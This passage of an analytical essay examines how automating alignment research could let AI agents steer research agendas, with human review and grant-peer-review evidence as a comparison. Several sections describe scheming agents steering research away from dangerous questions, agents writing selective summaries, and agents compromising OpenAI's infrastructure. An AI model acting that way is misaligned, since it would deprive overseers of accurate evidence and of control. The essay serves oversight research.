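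### From setting targets to judging grants

Bowkis and colleagues describe how the division of labour could change as automation advances. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of how likely the next system is to be safe, based on the whole body of research. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy that system and use it to help align the following generation.

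At an early stage, people set the targets and the high-level directions. Agents try to improve alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models for bad behaviour. People judge whether the agents have really improved a model or only its score, whether the experiments are broad enough, and what to conclude from the evidence as a whole. They might make this last judgement informally, for instance by surveying the research staff.

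At a later stage, agents invent new paradigms and metrics, propose directions within them and increasingly write the safety assessments. People evaluate what the agents produce, provide high-level steering and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. The paper gives weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem Wen and colleagues set their agents, and the score researchers use to measure progress on it as one example of what agents might invent. An agent that invents both the problem and the score decides what to study and how to measure success.

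Overseers choosing among AI proposals are in a similar position to a funding body, but they may have less variety to choose from. Funders usually choose among applicants who trained in different places, disagree with each other and readily criticise rival proposals. A laboratory may receive all its proposals from copies of one model. Bowkis and colleagues expect these agents' work to be more alike than work by different people, because the agents share their training. Ten proposals from ten copies could therefore offer a narrower choice than three proposals from three university groups.

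The plan also has a handover rule, under which agents take primary responsibility once they outperform people at all relevant alignment tasks. One of those tasks is steering a body of research, which Bowkis and colleagues themselves class as hard to supervise. Developers could show that agents write better code or design better experiments, but they have no comparable way to show that agents choose better agendas. They would therefore either never satisfy the rule or have to assume that agents are better at this task.

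### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Current practice at two leading developers looks most like the early stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes engineers who set a goal and let Claude, its AI model, choose the method. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, and it matched or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. But Anthropic reported large gaps in Claude's judgement when choosing goals, in both engineering and research. It said people were still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

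Anthropic describes the same division of work in the study by Wen and colleagues. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic called setting the direction the only meaningful role that people played. Its models have since improved at suggesting the next step in a research session, though a researcher still supplied the question in the test of this ability.

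By September, Anthropic was describing a larger role for Claude. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reported the new figure, which Anthropic published alongside three measurements of the pace of AI development. The percentage alone doesn't show how much of that work's direction Claude chose, because an AI system could lead projects from start to finish even if people had picked all of them.

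OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, is more explicit about who decides. The company says its staff choose research priorities and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research, an ambition it has kept since 2023 although the team no longer exists.

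Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's post an unusually detailed picture of how far automation has gone inside a leading AI company. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases. The first is deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces. OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

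These figures are good evidence that people remain closely involved in everyday research, but weaker evidence about influence over its direction. Code takes up a great deal of text, while an agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence. If a manager follows that recommendation, it affects months of work but adds almost nothing to the count. Interventions in a task also show only that someone corrected the work after choosing it. To measure influence over direction, OpenAI would have to record how often projects that people approved began as an agent's suggestion, and how often people rejected such suggestions.

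AI systems also help produce the measurements. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. At Anthropic, a copy of Claude judged whether sessions with Claude went well. By that measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also reports that its staff correct or redirect Claude less often than they did a year earlier. This could be because Claude's work has improved or because staff check less of it.

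Anthropic responds to the objection that humans still make the most important choices. It argues that breakthroughs are rare and most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On this view, a laboratory can move very fast even if its AI systems never develop good research taste.

That is persuasive for making AI systems more capable, where a failure usually shows up in a score or a crashed training run. It is less persuasive for alignment. Carlsmith notes that a team can try again after a failed training run, but may not get a second attempt after relying on a flawed safety argument for a dangerous system. Researchers also have to see a failure before they can fix it, and an AI system would hide some of the failures that alignment researchers worry about.

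### What is left of human steering

Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI systems do most of the work of AI development while people still set research directions and judge results. If so, the lack of a test of how well AI systems choose directions matters less, because people would make those choices.

Simple arithmetic gives this view some support. Suppose that choosing directions takes up 5% of a research team's time and agents take over the other 95%. The people can now spend all their time on direction. By a rule known as Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applies to its own organisation, the part that nobody has sped up limits the gain:

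maximum speed-up = 1 / (share of the work that people keep) = 1 / 0.05 = 20

At that limit, the team steers twenty times as much research and has twenty times as many hours for steering, so each choice gets as much human attention as before. OpenAI's ratio in August 2026, 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, suggests that it was well short of twentyfold. But Leike hoped to automate 99% of tasks or more, for a hundredfold gain. For that gain, this team would have to spend a fifth as long on each choice or hand four-fifths of the steering to agents. A laboratory can keep people fully in charge of direction if it accepts a lower maximum speedup, but that is hard to do when its competitors don't accept one.

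Even with the same number of hours, people would choose with less first-hand knowledge. A researcher who has run an experiment herself knows which results looked odd and which settings she tried and abandoned. When agents run it, she learns these things only if their summary includes them. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

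A good summary is also weaker evidence when a very capable system writes it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because few people could invent such a detailed and consistent story, though a superintelligent suspect could. This can affect a choice of direction even if no agent lies. An agent that has learned what reviewers like may describe a promising project more vividly than an awkward one, and a manager comparing the two summaries has no easy way to notice.

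The list of options matters as much as the evidence about them. Suppose a laboratory could run any of 40 projects, half of which have a benchmark. An agent shortlists ten, nine of which have a benchmark, because the agent has done well on such projects before. If the manager has no preference between projects with and without benchmarks, they will choose one with a benchmark 90% of the time from the shortlist, compared with 50% from the full list. The shortlist causes this shift, even though the manager makes every decision. This is agenda steering, meaning influence over which questions a body of research covers, whether or not anyone intends it.

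In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude look for problems that suited its abilities. Claude found links between his kind of calculation and ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, the links were often correct but scientifically unremarkable. Schwartz then worked with experts in those fields to steer the project towards questions they cared about.

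Human steering helped there because the experts had formed views of what mattered in their fields independently of Claude. Alignment researchers have such views too, but they disagree with one another more, and their field is young. If they come to rely on agents to keep up with the field, their views will become less independent of the agents.

The volume of work makes that reliance hard to avoid. At OpenAI's ratio, a researcher who spends two hours a day reading what agents have done has just under five minutes for each hour of agent work. At the twentyfold limit, she would have less than 50 seconds. The director of a large institute doesn't read everything either, but her staff trained in different places, compete for her attention and will tell her when a colleague's project isn't making progress.

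Anthropic's staff, working with its models, already produce more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue, and human review of code has become a bottleneck. To handle the growing volume of code, the company had an automated reviewer read every proposed change. A test on old code found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. A laboratory with too many research proposals will be tempted to do the same and let an AI system reject most of them before a person looks. That system would be much harder to test than the code reviewer, because no laboratory has a list of the good projects it turned down comparable to the list of missed bugs that past incidents provide.

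People keep the most control over decisions to stop work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On August 7, the company restricted where researchers could run its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed.

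Researchers quickly put most of the freed capacity to other uses. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop and implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's leaders could stop one kind of work within days, but many smaller choices by people with free machines determined what replaced it. Agents are well placed to suggest options for such choices.

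## Can a research programme mislead when every result in it is correct?

A research programme can mislead people even when every result in it is correct, because they judge an AI system's safety from the research as a whole, and the research may leave out a question that matters. Automated researchers could cause such gaps through agenda steering. The worry rests on five premises:

1. Developers decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use by relying on an overall safety assessment, which draws on a body of research.
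2. A correct result is evidence about the question it answers, and often reveals little about questions that nobody studied.
3. Automated researchers influence which questions the research covers.
4. Their influence favours some questions over others for reasons unrelated to how dangerous each problem is.
5. The people who write and read the assessment don't fully allow for the missing questions.

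If all five premises hold, an assessment can make a system look safer than it is without containing any false results, and rerunning the experiments would not reveal the problem. The argument depends most on the last premise, because a reader who knew what was missing could correct for the omission.

### Three ways to fail

Suppose a model may fail in three independent ways, each with a 10% probability. It may deceive its users, seek power, or behave badly only when it detects that nobody is watching. The chance that it has none of these faults is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. If a laboratory runs perfect tests for deception and power seeking and finds neither, the chance that the model is safe rises to 90%.

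It then stays at 90% however many more tests for deception and power seeking come back clean, because earlier tests have already ruled those faults out. A single perfect test for bad behaviour when unobserved would settle the matter, but nobody has studied that behaviour.

Real tests are imperfect, which gives a laboratory some reason to repeat them. Say that each test misses a fault half the time, independently of the others, and that the laboratory can afford 18 tests. If all 18 come back clean, the chance that the model is safe depends heavily on how the laboratory divided them:

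| Tests for deception | Tests for power seeking | Tests for bad behaviour when unobserved | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 97.2% |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 99.5% |

Moving two tests to the neglected question removes most of the remaining risk. A reviewer who checked all 18 tests in the top row would find nothing wrong.

A poor choice of research direction can create a false belief as well as waste time, depending on what the reader already knows. For a reader who knows of all three faults, 90% is the correct figure, and the only loss is the effort spent on redundant tests. But a reader who has never thought of the third fault would start at 81% and reach 100% after two perfect tests, while the true figure is still 90%. The results didn't mislead her about deception or power seeking, but she overestimates how much of the danger they covered.

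Lost time can also do harm by itself. If the laboratory releases the model on a fixed date, a test that nobody has run by then can't prevent the release, even if everybody knows it is missing.

The example is too pessimistic if faults tend to occur together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has a hidden goal that would produce all three faults, and that each fault has enough other causes to bring its total probability to 10%. Clean results on deception and power seeking would then rule out the hidden goal as well, and the chance that the model is safe would rise to 94.7%. Researchers who expect dangerous behaviour to have a common cause therefore have reason to worry less about gaps. Somebody would still have to find out whether the cause is common, and a research programme might never take up that question.

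### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the most developed account of how correct research could lead to a false conclusion. They assume that the agents are not scheming, meaning that no agent strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming agent could also mislead its overseers by steering research away from a dangerous question while reporting only true results.

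One argument is that people can't reliably supervise the steering of research because their record of judging directions is poor. Whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or spent years on unproductive ones. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Such cases show that experts can misjudge a direction together, but they don't show how often this happens.

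Science recovered from these mistakes because later work exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of correction works well in physics, where researchers can easily test most hypotheses, and less well in psychology. In alignment it could fail altogether, because developers might act on an overconfident assessment and deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

Their main example is a set of ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, their combined evidence means scheming is very unlikely. But all ten might assume the same account of what drives an agent's behaviour, and if that account is wrong, the evidence from all of them fails.

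Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose people first put the chance of scheming at 20%. Each paper reports a test that would catch a scheming model half the time, and every test comes back clean. If *p* is the chance that a scheming model would pass all ten tests, then:

chance of scheming = 0.2*p* / (0.2*p* + 0.8)

If the tests are independent, *p*, the chance that a scheming model passes all ten, is about one in a thousand, and the chance of scheming falls to 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared account is wrong, in which case none of the tests would catch a scheming model. That raises *p* to about 20% and leaves the chance of scheming at 4.8%, nearly 200 times as high.

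Ninety more papers built on the same account would leave the figure at 4.8%, while a single study establishing that the account was right would lower it to 0.02%. The choice of direction therefore affects how much weight the other evidence deserves, but a laboratory that measured progress by counting papers would see no reason to choose that study.

Some shared assumptions are easy to notice, as when two papers use the same technique. Others are much harder to find, such as those that come from agents sharing training data or reviewers sharing biases. Dependence within a group of papers is also hard to find when no two of them depend on each other. And dependence can appear suddenly. If the next model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

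Overseers could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, so that they had less evidence to combine. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, they would then have to trust the agent's judgement of which papers those are. Overseers could also trust all automated research less. That would limit overconfidence, but they still wouldn't know which assumption to test or which question was missing.

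### A measure that spread through cardiology

A metric is an assumption that a whole body of research can easily share. Bowkis and colleagues expect the metrics that agents invent to have flaws that reviewers are less likely to spot than flaws in a human's metric. Every later study that optimised such a metric would inherit its flaws, yet could truthfully report that the score had gone up.

Cardiologists had a similar experience with drugs for arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat. Arrhythmias come before most heart attacks, so many doctors thought suppressing them would prevent heart attacks. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a disagreement among researchers over how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which takes years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the arrhythmias stopped, which takes days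 or weeks.

Drug companies funded researchers who used the faster measure. These researchers used the money to publish prolifically, and they went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. Their measure became the default during the 1980s, even for researchers without industry funding. In 1989, investigators who had counted deaths in a large randomised trial reported that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

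The earlier studies could have been right that the drugs suppressed arrhythmias. The companies did not need to corrupt anyone, since Morganroth already held the same views before he worked with them. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began to study the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts and funded other researchers.

Holman and Bruner used a simulation to test whether selection alone could bias a field. In each run, 20 honest researchers compared two treatments, one that worked 50% of the time and one that worked 45%. They used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to learn from their own trials and their colleagues'. But each researcher measured success slightly differently, and some of their methods made the worse treatment look better.

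A company paid for extra trials by researchers whose methods favoured its drug by more than a set margin. These trials influenced other researchers' beliefs. When someone left the field, their replacement was more likely to copy a productive researcher's methods. The more the company spent, the less often the field settled on the better treatment, even though researchers changed their minds only in response to trial results.

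Public funding made this worse when it went to the most productive researchers, because the company's money had helped many of them become productive. Public funding helped when the agency ignored trials the company had paid for. Even without industry money, fields with very varied methods often settled on the worse treatment.

In a laboratory that runs automated researchers, computing time could have the same effect as the company's money. If managers give more of it to the kinds of project that produced the most results last month, projects whose results can be measured quickly will grow for the same reason the arrhythmia studies did. The parallel is limited because selection in the simulation has no effect when everyone uses the same method, and copies of one AI system may differ very little. But a group of copies might also lack an equivalent of the Harvard group, which had been counting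 deaths all along.

### Selective sharing and the tobacco industry

The heart-drug researchers misled themselves as well as their patients. Correct research can also mislead outsiders while the experts know the truth. For example, in 1954 the largest American tobacco companies and a public relations firm set up a committee that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, their strategy was to support science and use it to create doubt about the dangers of smoking.

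Most of the scientists who took the money did not share that doubt. Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991) surveyed researchers with council grants in *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe*. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reported that 93% of them strongly believed smoking causes most lung-cancer deaths. The council was spending $18 million a year on studies, which the industry said were chosen without regard to their results. The industry had less need to control the results because so few of the studies dealt with the question that threatened it, whether smoking harms health. In a 1989 survey, only one in six grantees said their research had anything to do with smoking and health.

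The scientists supported by the tobacco industry included Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who studied asbestos. His research was sound and showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. It was useful to tobacco companies because it gave them another cause of the disease to point to. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this "industrial distraction", the use of real and even important research to mislead people about a product's harms.

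Historians can't easily separate the effect of such research from the other things that delayed action on smoking, such as political donations and the fact that many doctors smoked. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, therefore built a model of just one part of the strategy, the selective sharing of other people's results. Scientists in the model compare an old treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that is in fact slightly better. Policy makers run no tests but listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sends the policy makers every result that happens to favour the old treatment.

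All of these results are genuine, and the propagandist has no influence over the scientists. Yet under many of the conditions Weatherall and colleagues tried, the scientists agreed on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

This works because small studies often point the wrong way by chance. If the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time, it will succeed in fewer than half of the patients in about 26% of ten-patient studies. With 100 patients the share falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%, so the propagandist has almost no misleading studies to send.

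Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help. If policy makers still listen to the same number of them, the extra scientists mainly give the propagandist more results that happen to point the wrong way. Automated research could create the same conditions, because the number of studies can grow very quickly while overseers have about the same amount of time to read them.

The person who selects the results need not intend any harm. Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result from each side in every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when they saw all the evidence. Review articles and university courses select results too. So does an agent that summarises a month of experiments for its overseers, and it might leave out the results that would have changed their minds.

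Selective sharing is easier to correct than agenda steering. Larger studies remove the chance results it depends on, whereas a larger study of asbestos would have revealed nothing more about cigarettes. The model's policy makers are also unusually trusting, because they treat what the propagandist sends as if nobody had selected it. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that real policy makers could consult more scientists or adjust for the possibility that someone has filtered the evidence.

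The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported a 2006 ruling in which a US judge found that the tobacco companies had also lied to the public and suppressed research for decades. The case shows that an industry found true results useful for misleading people, but it can't show how well those results would have worked without the lies.

Public agencies' agendas can also be skewed. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the US National Institute of Dental Research worked with the sugar industry while planning its 1971 programme against tooth decay. The programme focused on ways to reduce sugar's harm. In the same period, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan a programme whose main goal was a safer cigarette. The institute had sensible reasons to invite them, because they knew the product and would have to make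 any new version.

It is fairer to compare automated research with actual human research than with an ideal that human research has never met. The comparison should consider whether automated researchers would cover fewer of the important questions than people do, or leave gaps that are harder to notice. Cardiologists were eventually able to correct their mistake because some of them had never accepted the popular measure. Researchers with industry funding played leading parts in the trial that exposed the mistake.

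### Whether research agents narrow the search

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared ideas from AI agents with human papers. They divided the literature of 12 scientific fields into 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power. In each run, an agent received the titles and abstracts of five related papers and proposed one research idea.

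Tang and Yang tested five setups for generating ideas. The simplest was a single request to a language model. In another, two copies of the model discussed a plan, one playing a postdoctoral researcher and the other a PhD student. Four of the five setups could also search for more papers that had appeared no later than the starting papers. Tang and Yang combined each setup with five language models and collected 219,655 usable ideas. All of the instructions called for something new, and one called for an idea "unlike anything seen before".

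To measure how much ideas differed, they turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the distance between the lists. They also counted how many of the following year's most common keywords the ideas covered, and estimated each idea's impact from how often the most similar human-written papers were cited.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
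| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Coverage of the next year's common keywords | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Estimated impact | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were more alike than human papers in 11 of the 12 fields, with mathematics the exception. They also stayed closer to their starting papers than later human papers that cited at least one of them did.

Only 10.5% of the AI ideas had a research question that was missing from the five starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. This finding bears most directly on agenda steering. The agents almost always kept an existing question in computer science, the field closest to alignment research. Many human papers also apply a new method to an old question, so the 10.5% would be more informative if we had the same figure for human papers. Still, agents that behaved like this in a safety programme would keep finding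 new ways to test for deception and power seeking, and would rarely ask about anything else.

Using several models would have added little variety. Ideas from different models in the same area were 0.570 apart on average, only slightly more than AI ideas overall and less than human papers. A laboratory that buys its agents from several companies might therefore get less variety than it expects.

The study's limits may make the gap look larger than it is. A human paper can cite one of the starting papers in passing and be about something else, which increases the measured distance for people. The human authors had also read far more than five abstracts. The impact estimate is weak too, because when Tang and Yang tested it on human papers, its correlation with their actual citation counts was only 0.155.

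Four of the five models were also small, and much stronger ones exist now. The strongest in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, did as well as human papers on estimated impact. But its ideas were more alike than any other model's, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. This suggests that a model's ideas can become better without becoming more varied, though one model is too few to establish a trend.

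*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a similar finding from a study of story writing, in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less diverse. It also cites a review showing that language models can reduce or increase a group's diversity, depending on how people use them.

There is moderate evidence that research agents favour familiar questions for reasons unrelated to danger. Tang and Yang measured the variety of ideas, and a narrow set could still include every question that matters. None of their research areas concerned AI safety, so nobody can tell from their numbers how large the gaps in an automated alignment programme would be.

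### Whether more research would fill the gaps

A narrow search might be good enough if most progress comes from small improvements, as Anthropic argues. *FML-bench* (2026), which compared AI research agents on 18 tasks with fixed scores, gives this view some support. The best agent explored many branches and kept a journal of what it had tried, and its average improvement was 0.193 on a common scale. An agent using greedy hill-climbing, the simplest strategy in the comparison, achieved 0.192. Both agents moved far from their starting point but in only a few directions.

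Focused, incremental work therefore does well when somebody has already chosen the right score, but it doesn't help with the missing question in the example of the three faults. An agent that improved the tests for deception a little every day would make progress, but the chance that the model was safe would only approach 90%.

A stronger objection is that automation may make experiments so cheap that a laboratory could try everything and would hardly need to choose. Suppose that each agent has a 1% chance of picking the neglected question. If 100 agents choose independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one picks it, and with 1,000 agents it is almost certain. Under those conditions, using enough agents would solve the problem, and human researchers could never match their numbers.

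However, the agents may all avoid the question for the same reason, for instance because it has no benchmark. If they all make the same choice, 1,000 agents are no more likely to study the question than one. The similarity between different models' ideas in Tang and Yang's study suggests that real agents' choices are correlated, though probably not perfectly.

Agents also don't necessarily explore more when they have more time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents worked on open research questions. In trial runs, the agents often settled on an approach too early. The researchers then stopped them from writing their paper for the first 48 hours, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. They made some minor findings that the reviewers considered relevant,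 but didn't substantively answer either question.

Trying everything also requires a complete list of what to try. In the example of the three faults, agents might be able to test for bad behaviour when unobserved, and do so in an afternoon at almost no cost, but somebody would first have to think of testing for it.

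## How well do human experts pick research before it is done?

Human experts can often tell a weak research proposal from a strong one, but they are poor at ranking the strong ones. Their record matters because they now oversee the choices that automated researchers make and are the obvious standard for judging those choices. Most of the evidence comes from grant review, in which scientists score proposals before a funder decides which to pay for. Funders have kept these scores for decades, so researchers can compare them with later results.

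### What review scores predict

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks panels of scientists to score applications in their field. It converts each score to a percentile, with 0 the best, and funds applications roughly in that order until the money runs out. Economists compared these percentiles with the later results of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-up patents.

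The economists compared each grant with others that the same panel had scored in the same year, and controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. The scores therefore contained information that was not in the applicant's CV.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much bleaker conclusion. It included only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible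 score, 17% produced no citations.

Both findings can be true because individual grants can vary widely even when the average difference is modest. In the full data, the average grant received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of that standard deviation. A 15% advantage is useful to a funder that awards thousands of grants. A laboratory choosing between two good agendas chooses only once, so the 54% figure is closer to its situation.

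Some of the weakness that Fang and colleagues found comes from leaving out the poorly scored grants. Any predictor looks worse when the comparison covers only cases that did well on it, an effect known as range restriction. Suppose scores and later success both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications. Scores would then explain 25% of the variation in success. Among the best-scored fifth of applications, the correlation would fall to about 0.26 and scores would explain only 7% of the variation, even though the reviewers' judgment was just as good.

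The 1% figure matters to funders because their hard decisions are all about good applications, though it doesn't show that reviewers can't recognise a bad one. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels may be able to pick out the top 2% and the likely underperformers, but can't predict which of those in between will do better. The cut-off for funding usually falls between the top 10% and the top 20%, where scores barely predict performance.

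Neither analysis could include rejected applications, so if the panels had turned down a thousand brilliant proposals, these data would look the same.

Citations are also a flawed measure of research value. Reviewers and the scientists who cite papers work in the same fields and may follow the same fashions, which would make reviewers look more perceptive than they are. On the other hand, a reviewer may correctly favour a project that helps patients but attracts few citations. Fang and colleagues add that papers gathered about twice as many citations in 2004 as in 1980, while the NIH became more selective. Newer grants therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations, regardless of the reviewers' skill. The economists avoided this problem by comparing grants within the same year.

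### Whether reviewers agree with each other

Researchers can measure how much reviewers agree without waiting for the results of the research under review. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison recreated the NIH's grant review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Discussion raised agreement within each panel to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

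According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), each reviewer was internally consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses they found into a score.

Range restriction affects this study too, because all the applications were good enough to win funding eventually. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, by Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, showed how much that can matter. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, using 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each with three reviewers. The reliability of one reviewer's score was 0.37 or 0.43 over all 72, depending on the statistical method, but low and sometimes zero among only the best-rated applications. *When zero may not be zero* (2021), by the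 same researchers, found reliabilities above 0.6 for combined scores across the complete range of applications to the NIH and another reviewing body.

The largest recent study found lower figures without limiting itself to the best applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviews, each with reliability *r*:

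reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, four reviewers give a reliability of 0.5 and twelve give 0.75, which is commonly considered good. The Norwegian funders used three to five reviewers on average and reached 0.50 to 0.65. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers to reach 0.75, far more than most funders can find.

Removing harsh or lenient reviewers would barely help, because consistent harshness or leniency accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject to agree more, but these reviewers disagreed about 15% more, possibly because they noticed more of the issues on which informed people reasonably differ. Some disagreement of this kind is useful, since reviewers who all think alike will miss the same problems.

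*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, reports high agreement among reviewers in an EU funding scheme, even before they met to discuss a proposal. The studies are hard to compare because they use different review procedures and statistics, so the level of agreement in a new group of reviewers is uncertain until someone measures it.

### Funding by lottery

If reviewers can't rank good proposals, a funder could let them reject the weak ones and then draw lots among the rest. Fang and colleagues recommended this for the best 20% of NIH applications, and several funders now do something similar. *The Luck of the Draw* describes a scheme in which the British research charity Wellcome sorted applications into gold, silver and bronze. Gold applications had priority, and a lottery decided which silver ones to fund.

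Lotteries could also supply evidence that ordinary grant review lacks, because chance alone separates the winners from the losers. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery to choose among short-listed applicants since 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues treated the lottery as a randomised trial and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. This is a good way to measure how funding affects researchers' output, but it reveals less about reviewers' judgement, because the losers had no grant to pursue their ideas and applicants who missed the short list never entered the lottery.

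To test reviewers directly, a funder would have to let a panel choose some projects and a lottery choose others, then compare the results. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* sketches such a trial for a British health programme, with benefit to patients as the outcome. The trial would probably need to be large, since distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 9% one takes about 13,500 completed projects in each group.

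Reports on existing funding lotteries mostly cover cost and who applies. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, draws lots among applications that its fellows consider good enough. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that about 60% of applicants meet that standard and that applications have risen from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. One funder in Germany holds the lottery first and reviews only the applications it draws. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* estimates that this costs 68% less than ordinary review.

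These results show that lotteries are practical, but not whether they lead to worse research than a panel's choices. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 to study longer-term research outcomes, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25*.

### Ideas rated before and after the work

Two computer science studies came closer to a direct test, because researchers carried out the ideas whether or not reviewers had liked them. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 specialists in language technology to write one research proposal each on new ways of prompting language models. The proposals covered seven topics, including bias, safety and mathematics.

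An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote competing proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 ideas for each topic and ranked them, much as Leike suggested with a million alignment ideas. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct. The researchers tested both the system's top choices and a set that one researcher had picked by hand from its output. They also had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style, so that reviewers couldn't easily tell which came from people.

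Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 reviews without knowing the source of any idea. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the system's top choices an average of 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The system's choices scored lower for feasibility, 6.34 compared with 6.61, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The human ideas were probably not the specialists' best, since 37 of the 49 specialists thought of theirs on the spot.

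The reviewers often disagreed about which ideas were good. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and tested how often the groups agreed on which ideas belonged in the best and worst quarters. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two leading AI conferences agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time. The comparison isn't exact because the reviewers and papers differed, but it is some of the most direct evidence that experts find proposals harder to judge than results. The study's best AI judge matched the human reviewers' sorting only 53.3% of the time.

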